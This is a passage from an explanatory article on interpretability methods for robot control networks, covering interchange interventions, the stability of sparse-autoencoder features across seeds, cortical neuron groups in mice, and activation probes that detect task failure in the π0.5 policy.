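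Geiger and colleagues say that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept, but don't characterise *how* it does. In their account, an ablation treats the concept as either intact or erased. A swap, by contrast, has to give the right result for each value of the variable.

Commands are rarely exactly equal in a real controller, so their theory also allows approximate agreement. The researcher chooses how to measure the error, which swaps to include and how to summarise the results. For network B and the gap claim, the average error over the three swaps is about 2.7, when it should be zero. This result depends heavily on the choice of swaps, since a test that used only the kind of swap in the bottom row would give an error of zero.

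Like other edits to activations, a swap may produce a state that the network never reaches normally.

### Units, directions or whole layers

In the theory, Geiger and colleagues allow the matching part to be a single activation, a direction or a larger component, and they treat the choice as a hypothesis to test.

Suppose a controller holds the gap $d$ and the gripper's opening $q$ in two units, with activations $d+q$ and $d-q$. The commanded speed is 0.4 times their average, and the gripper command is half their difference. The base input has a gap of 20 and an opening of 3, and the source input has a gap of 5 and an opening of 1. Swapping only the gap should give a speed of 2 and leave the opening at 3.

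| What the researcher swaps | Activations afterwards | Speed | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23, 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Unit 1 | 6, 17 | 4.6 | −5.5 |
| Both units | 6, 4 | 2 | 1 |
| The average of the two units | 8, 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last swap works, so the function belongs to a direction, not to either unit. Geiger and colleagues call this swap a distributed interchange intervention. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps one coordinate and rotates back. When they trained a network on the shapes task instead of building it by hand, inspecting the weights revealed nothing about how it solved the task. But they could learn a rotation of a hidden layer under which the network matched the algorithm.

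Some researchers also allow nonlinear changes of coordinates, in case linear directions aren't enough. More freedom in choosing coordinates makes it easier to find a match that exists only in the data searched, so a researcher should test any match on swaps she didn't use in the search.

Swapping both units gives the right speed but also changes the gripper. A claim about a whole layer can therefore seem correct if nobody checks the other outputs. The replay of the last layer in π0.5's action expert has this weakness, because that layer determines everything the arm does. A more informative test is to find the layers where a researcher can swap one variable without changing the others.

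### Retrained copies, and retrained dictionaries

"Unit 12 controls turning left" may be true of one network and meaningless for another trained in the same way, because the order of the units is arbitrary. A claim about networks in general has to identify the unit by what it does. For example, a researcher could train twenty copies and count how many contain *some* unit that passes the swap test for the commanded turn. Even if only half do, the claim about unit 12 remains true of the original network.

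An SAE is itself a trained network. If a second SAE, trained on the same layer from different random starting weights, finds different features, then a feature's function may depend partly on the SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li kept the image networks fixed and trained five SAEs in each of three settings.

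Li paired each sampled feature with a feature in another SAE, choosing the pairs so that their directions agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then removed the two features separately and compared the resulting changes in the network's output, $\delta$ and $\delta'$, over the same 500 images. A pair passed if

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \le 0.25 .$$

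A second change in exactly the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

| Image network and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

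The matches are far better than chance. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, and none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches. But many functions that researchers might attribute to a feature would no longer hold if the SAE were retrained.

Fewer pairs seem to pass when the SAEs have more features. On DINOv2's layer 11, about 41% of pairs passed when Li trained SAEs with 6,144 features during development, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size. Replacing the match with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features raised the number of passes only slightly, from 304 to 345 in the worst setting. The failures therefore don't seem to come mainly from larger SAEs splitting one feature into several, which would leave no single match able to reproduce its effect.

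Similar directions weren't enough either. Li copied the SAEs, keeping every direction but reassigning the rules for when each feature is active, and none of the 640 pairs passed. Two features can push the activations in the same direction but on different parts of an image. Li also cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which subspaces reappeared across SAEs when single features did not, so a claim about a group of directions may be more stable than one about a single feature.

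Li did not test robot policies, so the share of stable features in a VLA could be higher or lower. The same check would be useful for the features whose removal stopped π0.5 from completing its tasks. If removing the matching features in a second SAE also caused the tasks to fail, the result would be less likely to depend on a single SAE training run.

### Borders and mixtures in the mouse cortex

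In brains, a neuron's position does carry information, and anatomists divide the cortex into areas partly by the shapes and connections of its neurons. *Dividing the cortex* summarizes a recent study in which Salimian, Grier and Kaufman asked whether these areas are also the right units for describing function. They recorded more than 39,000 neurons across five areas of the sensorimotor cortex while mice reached for drops of water at 15 positions.

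The measured features of neurons' activity often changed abruptly at the borders between areas, and between the parts of an area that serve different limbs. These features included how long each neuron stayed active, how sharply it preferred some targets and how closely its activity followed the target's location. Activity followed the target's location more closely in the motor areas than in the areas that process touch and body position.

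However, Salimian and colleagues found that four groups of neurons, each with a characteristic response, extended across the borders between areas and mixed where they overlapped. The areas differed largely because they contained different proportions of each group. "The motor cortex follows the target's location" can therefore be true on average even though many neurons there do something else and some neurons in other areas also follow the target's location.

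A layer of a robot policy could be specialised in this weaker sense, with more units of one kind than the next layer has but no kind that is found only in that layer. Researchers who compare only layer averages could not distinguish such a layer from one that does have a unique kind of unit.

The study examined how neurons respond but didn't test what happens without them, so it doesn't establish what any of the four groups does for the movement. The groups are also peaks in a continuous spread of responses. *Dividing the cortex* suggests that the findings may inform the design of networks for controlling robots, but only after researchers confirm the groups in humans and work out what they contribute to movement.

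### Reading along a direction, deleting a unit

Whether a variable belongs to a unit or a direction determines what an engineer can do with it. A direction works well for monitoring. Bhardwaj and colleagues read task progress from π0.5 with a single weighted sum of about 2,000 numbers, which takes 0.026 milliseconds, while an external model that processes the robot's video takes about 550 milliseconds. In simulation, the highest alarm score in a failed run exceeded the highest in a successful run about 91% of the time. When the alarm was set to trigger on 5% of successful runs, it caught 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end.

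On the real robot, how well the monitor told failing moments from normal ones varied between tasks. It scored 0.87 for stacking blocks (0.5 is chance) but only 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where it usually gave the normal moments the higher alarm score. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are too small to change the activations much, but this can't be the whole explanation, because probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 for pouring. With 20 test runs per task, some of the difference may be chance.

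None of this requires π0.5 to have a progress unit. If all 2,000 weights and activations contributed equally, deleting one unit would remove only 0.05% of the monitor's reading. If the policy itself uses progress, it could probably still do so after the deletion. The deletion would also disturb every other variable the unit helps represent.

Subtracting the whole direction removes more of a variable than deleting one unit, but other directions may hold the same variable, as they did for distance in MolmoBot. An engineer who wants to limit an arm's speed is therefore better off capping the command sent to the motors than looking for a speed unit to delete, because the cap works however the network represents speed.
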